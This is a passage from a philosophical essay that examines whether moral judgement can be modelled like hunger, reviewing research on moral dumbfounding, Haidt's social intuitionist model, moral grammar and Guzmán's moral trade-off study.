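If anger and guilt depend on beliefs about who did what to whom and whether it was intentional, they may follow fairly regular rules, and a model of them could include those beliefs. Researchers had to make a similar change to the model of hunger when they found that the sight of food quiets a mouse's hunger neurons before the mouse eats. Such regularity would weaken the support that premise 2 seemed to give premise 4, which relied on feelings seeming less orderly than principles.

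## Does reasoning change moral judgement or only defend it?

New information can clearly change a moral judgement. The woman on the train stopped being angry when she learned that somebody had pushed the man who stepped on her foot. Premise 3, however, is about reasoning. It holds that people mostly come up with reasons for their moral judgements afterwards, to defend them. If so, a philosopher who looks for the principle behind those reasons will learn how people argue, but not why they judge as they do.

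### The six links in Haidt's model

In 2001, Haidt turned this idea into the social intuitionist model, in which six links connect intuitions, judgements and reasoning. Suppose Anna and Ben hear that their colleague Robert has reported a friend to the boss for stealing.

1. *Intuitive judgement:* Anna feels at once that Robert did something wrong.
2. *Post hoc reasoning:* She looks for arguments to support this, and decides that he should have talked to his friend first.
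3. *Reasoned persuasion:* She gives Ben her arguments. If they persuade him, it is because they trigger a new intuition in him, perhaps by making him picture the friend's shock.
4. *Social persuasion:* Ben likes Anna, so her disapproval may be enough to make him disapprove too, whatever her arguments.
5. *Reasoned judgement:* Anna works out that Robert was right, and accepts this although it goes against her intuition.
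6. *Private reflection:* Anna imagines being another employee whom the boss might have blamed for the theft. This gives her a new intuition, that Robert was right. She then follows the stronger intuition or uses a rule to choose between them.

The first four links are the core of Haidt's model, and they allow reasoning to have an effect when it passes from one person to another. Popular versions of the argument usually stop after post hoc reasoning, which makes it sound as if reasoning never changes anyone's mind. In Haidt's model, Ben can answer Anna with his own arguments, which may give her new intuitions, and so on. Haidt expects them to end up closer together if at least one of them began without a strong intuition. If they begin with strong and opposite intuitions, as people often do about abortion, he expects the arguments to achieve little and perhaps to drive them further apart.

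Haidt thinks people seldom change their own minds by reasoning alone, and do so mainly when their first intuition is weak and they have mental capacity to spare. A strong intuition tends to persist even when someone reasons to a different conclusion, so Anna might defend Robert in conversation and still feel he betrayed his friend. Haidt makes a partial exception for philosophers, whom he describes as one of the few groups that research has found to reason well.

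Haidt stresses that the model describes how people judge and is not advice on how to judge. He cites evidence that people who follow their moral intuitions can cause disasters in public policy.

Much of Haidt's evidence comes from research on non-moral judgement. In one of the exceptions he cites, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides, accepted the findings they liked and criticised the rest. However, the review *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that most demonstrations of such bias involve people's judgements about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are. People often judge the morality of strangers, and then they have less to gain from a particular answer. The review does find evidence of bias in moral cases, but Haidt's model needed a more direct test.

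### Julie and Mark

The best-known test uses a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France during a university vacation. One night they decide it would be interesting and fun to make love. Julie is on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret that makes them feel closer. The question is whether it was OK for them to make love.

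In *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), an interviewer put this question to about 30 students at the University of Virginia and then challenged their answers. The interviewer told students who mentioned inbreeding that the couple had used two kinds of contraception, and told those who mentioned emotional harm that there had been none. The share who thought the act was OK rose from 20% to 32%, so about two thirds still condemned it after the interviewer had answered their arguments. Many said it was "just wrong" or admitted they could not explain why.

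The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which they defined as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". The interviews also included a story about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a human corpse from the lab where she works, and one about Heinz, who steals a drug to save his dying wife. Students defended their views about Heinz much better than their views about the siblings.

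In a follow-up, half the participants did a distracting task during the interview. According to Haidt and Björklund's summary, quoted in Butterfill's lecture notes (also called *Moral Dumbfounding*), the distraction made people more dumbfounded but did not change their verdicts or how easily the interviewer could persuade them. One would expect this if the verdicts came from intuition and people needed attention only to find reasons for them.

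The famous original study was small and was never peer reviewed. The share of students who approved rose by more than half during a short interview, so the study doesn't show that arguments have no effect.

### Did people believe that the act was harmless?

The study depends on the assumption that the students had run out of reasons, but they still had one if they thought Julie and Mark had taken a stupid risk. The philosopher Peter Railton makes this objection with a story about siblings who play Russian roulette for fun. The gun doesn't go off, and they enjoy the experience. Most people would still condemn them, and it would be silly to reply that nobody got hurt, because the siblings could not have known that beforehand. Julie and Mark could not have known that sex would leave their relationship unharmed either.

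In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) compared the siblings to a drunk driver who happens to get home safely. They also doubted that people believed the happy ending. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average). They found it much harder to believe that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

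Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. The interviewers told 19 of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their verdict, but most withdrew reasons they had given. Among all 21, the average number of reasons chosen from a list fell from 2.0 to 0.3. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. They looked as dumbfounded as Haidt's students, yet none of the 21 believed the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers asked 17 of them about this mismatch, all 17 agreed they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressure to do so, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could happen.

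In a final study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to condemn the siblings. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the act would do no harm and also thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had still condemned the act. When an interviewer pointed out the conflict, one woman changed her verdict and another gave up the principle. One man said he had only meant to describe what society thinks. The last man saw the inconsistency but did not resolve it, so the researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

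That figure is misleadingly low, because 39 of the 53 students could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever they did. The verdicts are more informative. Of the 14 students with no reason to condemn the act, 10 approved of it, compared with only about 7 of the other 39. People's verdicts therefore matched their beliefs and principles fairly well, which would be surprising if they were condemning the siblings purely out of revulsion. Disgust predicted condemnation when the researchers considered it alone, but not once they accounted for whether people believed the relationship would survive.

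It is less clear whether the students' verdicts or their beliefs about harm came first. They gave their verdicts in one survey and their beliefs four weeks later, so they might have come to expect harm because they already thought the act was wrong. Haidt had raised the same problem about an earlier study, in which people who opposed abortion tended to think that life begins at conception. They may have opposed abortion because of that belief, or adopted the belief because abortion already felt wrong to them.

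Royzman and colleagues accept that people who judge an act wrong are quick to infer that it is harmful. They reply that someone who sincerely expects harm, however they came to expect it, has a reason and so is not dumbfounded. I think this answers Haidt's claim about dumbfounding but not premise 3, which is about whether the reason or the judgement comes first.

### Later studies of dumbfounding

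McHugh (2018), in *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!"*, repeated the interviews with 31 people in Ireland. The story of Julie and Mark dumbfounded 18 of them, the story about eating human flesh 11, the footbridge case 3, and Heinz none. The number who condemned Julie and Mark fell from 26 to 20, while the number who thought they had done nothing wrong rose from 5 to 11. Nearly a quarter of those who first condemned the siblings therefore ended up seeing nothing wrong, even though this type of experiment is famous for showing that arguments have little effect.

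Dumbfounding seems to be about as common when people answer on a computer as when they are interviewed. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) report that people admitted to having no reason in 17% of interview responses. When people could choose this answer on a computer, they did so in 20% of responses in a college sample and 16% in an online sample.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, the same research group, answered Royzman in *Reasons or Rationalisations*. They argue that people can endorse a reason without having based their judgement on it. For example, someone who turned down a swim because it was too much effort may agree when a friend adds that the beach will be crowded, even though the crowd had nothing to do with the decision.

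Researchers gave Julie and Mark's story to 110 people online, and 20 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Royzman's criteria left only 14 of the 110 eligible, and none of them was dumbfounded. The researchers then excluded people only if they had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it in their own words. That left 52 people, of whom 8 were dumbfounded.

This new criterion probably overcorrects, since people can have a reason and fail to type it into a box. The 22 participants who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did are better evidence against Royzman, because twelve of them had endorsed one of the beliefs that were supposed to explain why others condemned it.

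Only 8 of the 110 people changed their judgement, and the researchers suggest this was because a computer exerts less social pressure than an interviewer. If they are right, some of the people who changed their minds in the interviews were responding to the interviewer more than to the arguments. This would fit Haidt's social persuasion link, although some of these people may only have pretended to agree.

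Dumbfounding also occurs outside the West. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that half of a group of 42 Chinese students were dumbfounded by at least one of four stories, as were 89 of 181 Indian participants. In India, the footbridge case dumbfounded more people (26%) than the Julie and Mark story did (18%), which would be surprising if dumbfounding came from revulsion at broken taboos. The figures may be a little too high, because participants who said they had a reason then had to type it, so saying they had none was less work.

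McHugh and colleagues explain dumbfounding by how people learn moral categories. Children learn to treat incest as wrong from how others behave, and hardly anyone discusses why it is wrong. After enough repetition, the judgement becomes automatic. A judgement can also become automatic, they argue, when someone deliberately applies a rule many times. A vegetarian who thought hard about animal suffering years ago may now see a steak and judge, before any new reasoning, that eating it would be wrong. That intuition exists because of the earlier reasoning.

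Anthropologists have found something like dumbfounding in Madagascar. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that the Malagasy people they lived with expect incest to ruin crops, overturn canoes and kill children, even if the couple did not know they were related. When the anthropologists asked why, people gave many answers, none of which satisfied even themselves. Astuti and Bloch think incest seems to these people to threaten the whole system of kinship, and with it every rule about how to treat parents, elders and ancestors. They suggest that something similar may have troubled the American students. If so, the students had a reason, but it was too broad for them to put into a sentence.

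None of these explanations implies that moral judgements lack a pattern. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few could state the rule they are following. Dumbfounding is good evidence that people can judge without knowing why, so it supports part of premise 3. It gives very little support to premise 4, the claim that the judgements need not follow any simple principle.

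### Arguments that change verdicts

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) tested whether the quality of an argument affects moral judgement. Participants read about Julie and Mark together with either a strong or a weak argument for accepting what they did. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it produces unhealthy children, so this disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who used contraception. The weak argument was that making love increases the amount of love in the world. Some participants had to answer immediately, while others had to wait two minutes.

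Which argument people had read made little difference if they answered immediately. Those who had time to think judged the act more acceptable after the strong argument than after the weak one. Social pressure can't easily explain this, because both arguments had the same conclusion. Haidt could say that the strong argument worked by triggering a new intuition. But if that intuition appears only when the argument is good and the person has had time to think about it, reasoning plays a large part in the judgement.

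People may accept a conclusion during an experiment but soon forget it, so Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) looked at what students bought for lunch. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or, as a control, giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

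The researchers also had 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the control group. Students would be unlikely to change their lunch to please their teacher, though they might give the questionnaire answers they think their teacher wants.

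But the class included more than an argument. The video might have upset students, and they might have followed classmates who spoke against meat. In a follow-up study, the same researchers showed a film with factory-farm footage to only half the students. The share who thought that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't. Meat purchases fell again. So students changed their opinions even without the footage, though the discussions could still have worked partly through social persuasion.

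These experiments show that reasoning can change moral judgements, but not how often it does. The students had a teacher, an assigned reading and nearly an hour to talk, and people make most moral judgements without any of these. Premise 3 is only that reasons *mostly* come after the judgement, which could well be true of the judgements people make while reading the news or gossiping about a colleague.

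### Philosophers and the order of cases

If anyone reasons their way to moral judgements, professional philosophers should. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral cases, including the two trolley cases, in different orders. People who read about pushing the man first tended to judge hitting the switch more harshly than people who read about the switch first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

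After the cases, the researchers also asked about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The order in which philosophers had read the cases affected whether they endorsed this principle. Many had presumably known it for years, yet they seem to have adjusted it to fit the verdicts they had just given. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, because it comes from the people Haidt was most willing to exempt.

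In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the effect of order by making some participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case. Neither this nor expertise in the topic made philosophers less sensitive to order. This seems to conflict with Paxton's result, in which a delay helped. Perhaps time to think helps people evaluate an argument they are given, but is less useful when they have to notice an influence they are unaware of.

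The order effect may come partly from reasoning. Someone who has just said that it is wrong to kill one person by pushing him may feel bound, for consistency, to say that it is also wrong to kill one person with a switch. Reasoning of this kind changes judgements, but it would be a poor way to find out which judgements are correct, because a different starting point would have led to a different answer.

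### Reasoning towards impartiality

Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that defending our interests in public can commit us to rules that go against those interests. Suppose a hunter wants more meat than the others in his group. "Because I want it" will not persuade them, so he has to offer a reason they could accept, such as that he took the greatest risk. But this reason applies to everyone. If someone else takes a greater risk next week, the hunter must let him have the larger share or admit that the reason was a pretext.

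Singer thinks this process is hard to confine to the group. Once people are used to asking for reasons that do not depend on who is speaking, they can ask why their own group's interests should count for more than those of outsiders. The outsiders could say the same about their own group. In Singer's view, this eventually leads to giving equal consideration to everyone's interests, including those of animals. People may have begun to reason because it helped them survive, but they can follow an argument to conclusions that do not help them survive.

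Singer's account and Haidt's reasoned persuasion link both start with people giving each other reasons. Haidt focuses mostly on how an argument affects the listener. Singer adds that it also affects the speaker, who then has to accept what the argument implies.

Singer's argument has a gap, though, because a reason can apply to everyone without being impartial in his sense. The principle "All parents should put their own children first" mentions no particular person and applies to every parent, yet parents who follow it do not treat all children equally. Requiring general reasons rules out "because I'm me", but it is not enough to establish equal consideration for everyone. Singer can reply that favouring one's own children is a custom or an instinct that itself needs justification, but someone who thinks it needs none has not obviously made a mistake in reasoning.

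The philosopher William FitzPatrick makes a more general case that moral reasoning is not just a product of evolved feelings. Natural selection gave people the ability to think, but it does not explain every conclusion they reach. A mathematician believes a new theorem because she has followed the proof, not because the belief helped her ancestors to have children. FitzPatrick calls this kind of thinking autonomous reflection, meaning that it is guided by the standards of the subject and that evolved dispositions do not determine its conclusions. He thinks that some moral beliefs may come from it too. For example, someone might decide that slavery is wrong by examining every defence of it and finding that they all fail.

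The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, even when they dislike the result, but moral arguments usually rely at some point on a premise that people accept because it seems right, such as that suffering is bad. If evolved feelings supply those premises, the reasoning that follows could be autonomous even though its starting points are not. FitzPatrick's point still applies to anyone who *assumes* that all moral beliefs come straight from evolved feelings, since the argument needs to show this.

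### The need for consistency

One reply to both philosophers is that the need for consistency is itself a feeling. Haidt describes "coherence motives", which lead people to change their beliefs to avoid contradicting themselves. On this view, Singer's hunter gives up the larger share because contradicting himself would be uncomfortable, so feeling still determines what he does.

The reply is right that an argument would not move someone who did not mind contradictions. But discomfort with contradictions does not determine which conclusions follow from which premises. An accountant may check a column of figures because she hates making mistakes, but that does not explain why the total is 412. In the same way, discomfort might explain why a student thinks again about eating meat, but one has to look at the argument to explain why she ends up opposed to factory farming in particular.

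The need for consistency still leaves a lot open. The two women in Royzman's final study faced the same conflict between a verdict and a principle, and one became consistent by giving up the verdict, the other by giving up the principle. A person can also remove a contradiction by changing what they believe about the facts. Haidt cites research in which people who wanted to believe that the world is fair blamed innocent victims for their own suffering, which made their beliefs more consistent without improving their moral judgement.

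So reasoning can show people that they have to change something without showing them what to change. They may often give up whichever commitment they feel less strongly about. If so, two people could both reason carefully and end up with different principles because they began with different feelings. This is a problem for normative formalization, but not the one premise 3 describes, since reasoning would have changed both people's judgements.

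### Why nobody can argue a person out of hunger

A good argument can stop a hungry person from eating. A patient whose doctor explains that they have to fast before an operation won't eat, but will still be hungry, however good the doctor's reasons are. Learning something about a particular food, such as that a stew contains dog, can sometimes destroy the appetite for it, but the person usually still wants something else to eat.

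An argument can change a moral judgement itself, as well as behaviour. The students who came to think that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical changed their opinion of buying a burger, though some of them probably still liked the smell of one, just as the fasting patient still wants the sandwich.

Moral *feelings* sometimes persist despite reasoning, as hunger does. A person who decides that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong may still shudder at the story. Haidt would say that the old intuitive judgement survives beneath the new one. One could equally say that the person has changed their judgement but kept the feeling, which would be impossible if the judgement were the feeling. Either way, the person has reached a verdict by reasoning, and hunger has no equivalent of that verdict.

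This difference also affects what a model has to include. A researcher predicting how hungry someone will be on Friday needs to know what they have eaten and when they expect to eat again, but predicting what they will think that day about eating meat may require knowing which arguments they have heard since Monday and whether they had time to think about them.

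## Can moral judgement be modelled as hunger is?

A model of hunger can start from things the body measures. Hormones carry information about the energy supply to the hypothalamus, and the tongue and gut respond to food in much the same way in every healthy mouse. A moral judgement has no such starting point. Suppose a woman sees a man take an umbrella from the stand in a café. She would see the same thing whether the umbrella was his, a friend had lent it to him, or he was stealing it. Whether she condemns him depends on what she believes about ownership and permission, concepts she had to learn.

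Hunger, like moral judgement, uses learned information, since mice respond more strongly to a chocolate-flavoured pellet once they are familiar with it. But when a mouse eats the pellet, its body detects how much energy the pellet contained. The body has no comparable way to check the information behind a moral judgement, such as whether a man had permission to take an umbrella.

Some of the inputs to social behaviour are nearly as simple as the taste of food. Cosmides and colleagues give the example of a hungry infant's cry, which makes milk flow in a nursing mother. But no sense organ can detect their other example, a run of failed hunts so long that bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

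Moral judgements also don't depend on any particular sense. Browne's review *A Science of Morality?* explains that the psychologist Marc Hauser, in *Moral Minds* (2006), argued that the same principles apply whether people see an event, imagine it, hear about it or read about it. If an evolved mechanism produces these judgements, something must connect it to concepts such as theft, promise and intention, however the information arrives.

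### How an innate circuit could respond to another person

The most detailed recent proposal about this connection is Steven Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex, the amygdala and some other areas start with random connections and learn from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits that genes specify, including those for hunger, pain and social instincts.

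The difficulty is that learned concepts have no labels. Each person's cortex builds its own huge web of associations, which Byrnes compares to a database with entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Some pattern in this web is active when the person thinks a friend is miserable. An innate circuit for compassion should respond to that pattern, but the genes cannot specify which one it is, because it did not exist until the person learned it.

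Byrnes thinks the brain gets around this indirectly. Suppose Clara runs into her friend Omar, who is miserable.

1. Simple detectors in Clara's brainstem respond to a human face, voice or way of walking. They switch on an innate signal that means, roughly, "another person".
2. Clara's brain has learned which thoughts usually accompany this signal, so thinking about Omar can switch it on even when he isn't there. Fear of spiders spreads in the same way, which is why people jump when someone tells them there is a spider behind them.
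3. The signal briefly draws Clara's attention away from her own body. The part of her cortex that represents bodily feelings no longer has to match her own state, so it settles on whatever fits her other thoughts. Those are about Omar, so it represents misery.
4. Other cells have learned from Clara's own past misery to turn this representation into a signal that the innate circuits can use. They now send that signal.
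5. An innate circuit receives "another person" and "misery" together, and reacts to the combination. It needs no information about who Omar is.

The cells in step 4 must learn only while Clara is attending to her own body. If they also learned while she was looking at Omar, they would gradually stop responding to his misery, because she isn't miserable herself at those moments.

Byrnes then uses these parts to build a circuit for compassion and spite. He draws it as a diagram, but a rough formula would be:

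reaction = F × A × P

P is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, A is how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them, and F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If P is −2 and A is 1, Clara's reaction to a friend (F = 1) is −2, so his misery makes her feel bad. Her reaction to an enemy (F = −1) is +2, so she enjoys his misery.

Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with Clara, and that person is usually thinking about her at the time. The pleasure she detects in other people is therefore often pleasure with *her*, and she learns to seek it. Byrnes thinks this desire is central to seeking status and following norms.

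This does not yet explain moral judgement. A desire for approval could explain why Clara doesn't steal, but she can also condemn a theft that nobody noticed or was upset by. Byrnes infers from his theory that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to *feel*, not to what they think or see. Yet the woman on the train forgave the man who stepped on her foot because of his intentions, not his feelings. On Byrnes's account, intentions could affect her anger only through what she has learned, so a full model of her judgement would have to include that learning.

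The evidence is also much thinner than it is for hunger. Byrnes's proposed mechanism is plausible, but nobody has observed it. He is confident about the innate detectors and the learning in step 2, fairly confident about steps 3 and 4, and calls the particular social circuits "much more new and speculative". He can only guess where the "another person" signal is. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them, but points out that the result doesn't require his circuit, since rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. He suggests looking for the signal by finding the brainstem's face detector and examining the cells it connects to.

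### Can genes refer to a learned concept?

Some writers draw a stronger conclusion from the lack of labels. They argue that genes cannot build a circuit that becomes active when, and only when, a person thinks about being cheated, death or their family. If so, most of what people care about must come from simple innate rewards and a lot of learning. Like Byrnes, these writers are mainly interested in how to design AI systems, but their claim is about brains and has to be settled with evidence about brains.

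If concepts end up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, genes could wire a circuit to that place, but this would not easily explain why people born blind care about others as much as sighted people do. In their brains, areas that normally process vision take on other functions, so their concept of a person may well be somewhere else, and a circuit wired to the usual place would miss it.

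If the argument is right, it counts against the more ambitious theories of moral modules. A mechanism for detecting cheaters has to respond to cheating, which can involve a broken promise, a forged signature or a missing tattoo. These seem to share no simple sight or sound.

However, a simple cue can be enough to pick out a complicated concept if it appears at the right time. A newly hatched chick follows the first large moving thing it sees. This is nearly always its mother, and the chick soon learns to recognize her in particular. The cue is crude, so chicks sometimes attach themselves to a human, but it works often enough for natural selection to have favored it. The kinship index that Lieberman and colleagues proposed would work similarly, and would also make mistakes, such as treating an adopted sibling as a blood relative.

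Another objection is that the brain had circuits for fear, hunger and aggression long before it had a large cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting what these circuits will do to the body, its concepts become connected to them as it learns. The thought of a stranger with a knife then sets off fear without any gene specific to knives.

These objections show that genes can influence what people feel about learned concepts, which the argument's defenders mostly accept. They don't show that genes can specify a reaction to cheating as such. Moral feelings could still have evolved, but this suggests that the cues that trigger them are cruder than the moral concepts the feelings become attached to. A model of someone's moral judgements would then need a lot of information about that person's upbringing.

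The argument also assumes that people learn nearly all their concepts from scratch. Hauser disagrees, holding that children are born with the tools for analysing an action into its causes, intentions and consequences, and that their culture supplies the particular norms. If he is right, a moral mechanism doesn't have to find the concept of intention in a web of learned patterns, because the mechanism and the concept are both innate.

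### A grammar of action

Hauser took this view from a research programme that models moral judgement on language. In *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), the legal scholar John Mikhail presents a model in which people unconsciously convert a story into a structured description of what someone did, then apply rules to that description. His 2011 book on the model includes definitions of homicide and battery (a legal term for harmful or unwanted contact with someone's body) and a prohibition of both.

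The model also uses the doctrine of double effect, which is more lenient towards harm caused as a side effect than harm used as a means to an end. Applying it requires putting the events in order and marking which of them the person's plan depends on.

In the switch case, the person throws the switch, and the five people are safe as soon as the train turns onto the side track. The train then hits the man on that track (a battery) and kills him (a homicide). The plan would have worked just as well without him there, so both harms are side effects, and the doctrine permits throwing the switch.

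In the footbridge case, the person takes hold of the man, throws him off the bridge and causes the train to hit him. Mikhail counts each of these as a battery. The train stops only because it hits him, so all three batteries are means to saving the five, and the doctrine forbids them.

The man's *death* is a side effect in both cases. His body stops the train, and the plan would succeed even if he survived. A rule against killing as a means would therefore treat the two cases alike, but a rule against battery as a means would distinguish them. A formal model is useful for this kind of precision, because most people who discuss the footbridge case describe it as killing one person to save five and don't notice that the man's death isn't necessary.

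The model gives the usual verdicts. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) reported the difference in verdicts between the cases, with data from 40 people. One participant wrote: "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used a public website to survey about 5,000 participants from 120 countries, most of them English-speaking. Turning the train was permissible according to 89%, and pushing the man according to 11%. Most participants could not give a justification that explained their verdicts, which suggests that whatever rule they were following was unconscious.

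These two cases differ in several ways, including physical contact. Hauser and colleagues therefore added a pair of cases in which someone throws a switch. The side track now loops back towards the five people, so the train will still reach them unless something on the loop stops it. In one version, a heavy man stops it. In the other, a heavy object stops it, but a man is standing in front of the object. Hitting the man is a means in the first version and a side effect in the second. When it was a means, 56% of respondents thought it permissible to throw the switch, compared with 72% when it was a side effect.

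The distinction between means and side effects matters, but it explains less than the model requires. It made a difference of 16 percentage points in the matched pair, compared with 78 points between the original cases. A majority approved even when the man was a means. If people had an unconscious rule against battery as a means, we would expect most of them to disapprove. The distinction seems to be one consideration that people weigh against others. Physical force is another, and Greene and colleagues argue in *Pushing moral buttons* (2009) that its effect interacts with the effect of intention.

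Hauser's involvement in the survey is a reason for caution. In 2010, Harvard found him responsible for eight instances of scientific misconduct, and in 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity concluded that he had fabricated and falsified data. Those findings concerned other research, mostly experiments with monkeys, and are good reason to doubt what he wrote about which parts of morality humans share with other primates. They cast little doubt on the main survey result, because Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke had found it without him, Bago and colleagues found a similar pattern in 45 countries, and *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* has since reported it again. The figures for the looping track depend more on his laboratory's website, although Mikhail and three others were also authors.

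In the grammar's account of emotion, unlike Greene's, horror at an act comes after an unconscious analysis of the act. Browne illustrates this with someone who is shocked by a remark. The shock feels immediate, but the listener's brain must first have worked out what the words meant. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* provides a little support for this account. It predicted that more severe consequences would arouse stronger emotion and so make people less willing to act, but it found no evidence that severity made a difference. This fits a rule against battery as a means, which would apply whether the man was going to die or only be bruised. However, people may not feel much more about a death than about a lost leg when they only read about them in a questionnaire.

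The weakest part of the model is the step from the story to the description. The stories say that someone pushes a man or throws a switch, and the reader has to work out that the push is a battery, which depends on consent. A surgeon who cuts a patient open commits battery if the patient refused or agreed only to a different operation, but not if the patient agreed to this one. Once someone has decided which contacts are batteries and which are means, a computer could easily apply the rule. Most of the difficulty of modelling moral judgement lies in that earlier decision, which requires learned concepts that hunger mostly doesn't need.

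### Weighing one moral value against another

If people weigh moral considerations, a model should describe how. The trolley cases are not much use for this because they offer only two options. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues devised a dilemma with options in between. Two countries are at war, and one is certain to win. It can end the war sooner by bombing the other country's civilians, which would save more soldiers than it would kill civilians. Participants said how many civilians, if any, the winning country should sacrifice.

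Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind gives every outcome a level of rightness, works out which outcomes are available and picks the one that is most right. They fitted a formula to the participants' average answers. It has two parameters, and since one of them was always close to 2, the formula is approximately:

rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

Here c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, both in millions. The weight α runs from 0, if only soldiers count, to 1, if only civilians do. It was 0.61 when the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

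Suppose that 6 million soldiers are at risk and that each civilian death saves two of them. The formula gives these results:

| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Rightness if soldiers are conscripts | Rightness if soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.03 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

The most right option is to spare 1 million civilians if the soldiers are conscripts, and 2 million if they volunteered. The square roots make compromises more right, because saving the first million lives in either group adds more rightness than saving the next million.

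An average can look orderly even if the individuals behind it are not, so Guzmán and colleagues also tested whether each person's answers were consistent. They used revealed preference, a method from economics that infers what people prefer from what they choose over the available alternatives. Their standard, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, roughly requires that a person's choices never imply that one option is both better and worse than another.

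For example, suppose killing 2 million civilians would save 6 million soldiers, and Dana decides to spare all the civilians. Her choice implies that sparing 2 million civilians is at least as right as saving 6 million soldiers, and therefore better than saving only 5 million. Now suppose it takes 3 million civilian deaths to save 5 million soldiers, and Dana decides to save all the soldiers. She could have spared 2 million of the civilians and still saved about 2 million soldiers, which is clearly better than sparing 2 million civilians and saving no soldiers. Her second choice therefore implies that saving 5 million soldiers is better than sparing 2 million civilians, which contradicts her first, so no formula of this kind could produce both answers.

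The participants were 1,745 adults in the United States, who were each paid a dollar to take the survey online. Each judged 21 scenarios with different numbers, then judged all 21 again after a change in who was willing to take part in the war. A set of 21 answers could contain up to 152 violations. The median was 61 for simulated people who answered at random, and 45 for simulated people whose answers responded to the numbers as the participants' did on average but were otherwise random. Between 71% and 78% of the real participants had no violations, depending on the version of the story.

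The 367 participants who always spared all the civilians, or always saved all the soldiers, could not contradict themselves. Consistency is more impressive among the 71% of participants who chose a compromise at least once, and between 58% and 64% of them had no violations. By comparison, when the researchers took consistent sets of answers to the original version and changed one answer in each at random, only 39% of the sets remained free of violations.

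Guzmán and colleagues argue that conscious reasoning could not have produced this, because a person would have to track up to 435 comparisons between options. They also say that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises. This second claim is too strong. Someone who always sacrificed half the civilians would also be consistent, apart from rounding, because the halfway option always maximizes c × s, and following this rule takes no moral sensitivity. Most participants can't have been following it, since on average they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, but some of those who passed could have been.

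The study also tested Greene's theory. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that the alarm people feel at harming an innocent person works as an absolute demand, which the mind cannot weigh against other values. If so, compromises should be rare, because even a compromise kills civilians. Greene replied that his theory does not rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that the theory still can't explain why people's compromises were so consistent. Their argument is the stronger one for the war dilemma. But a question about millions of anonymous civilians may not set off the alarm, and people might be much less willing to compromise if they had to picture themselves pushing someone.

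These results bear on premise 4, that moral judgements need not follow any simple, consistent principle. In this dilemma, most people's judgements followed a consistent pattern, and a short formula describes the average. But the formula changes with the story. Guzmán and colleagues think the mind constructs a new measure of rightness for each situation and then discards it. People could therefore be consistent within each situation even if no single principle covers all situations.

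The main thing the model of moral judgement lacks, compared with the model of hunger, is an independent measurement. Researchers can measure how much energy a mouse lacks before they see what it eats. But they can find α only by asking people for moral judgements, and they then use it to predict more judgements of the same kind. The formula predicts how answers will change when the numbers change, but it can't predict that a volunteer's life will count for less than a conscript's, or by how much. Guzmán and colleagues leave open how the mind arrives at these weights.

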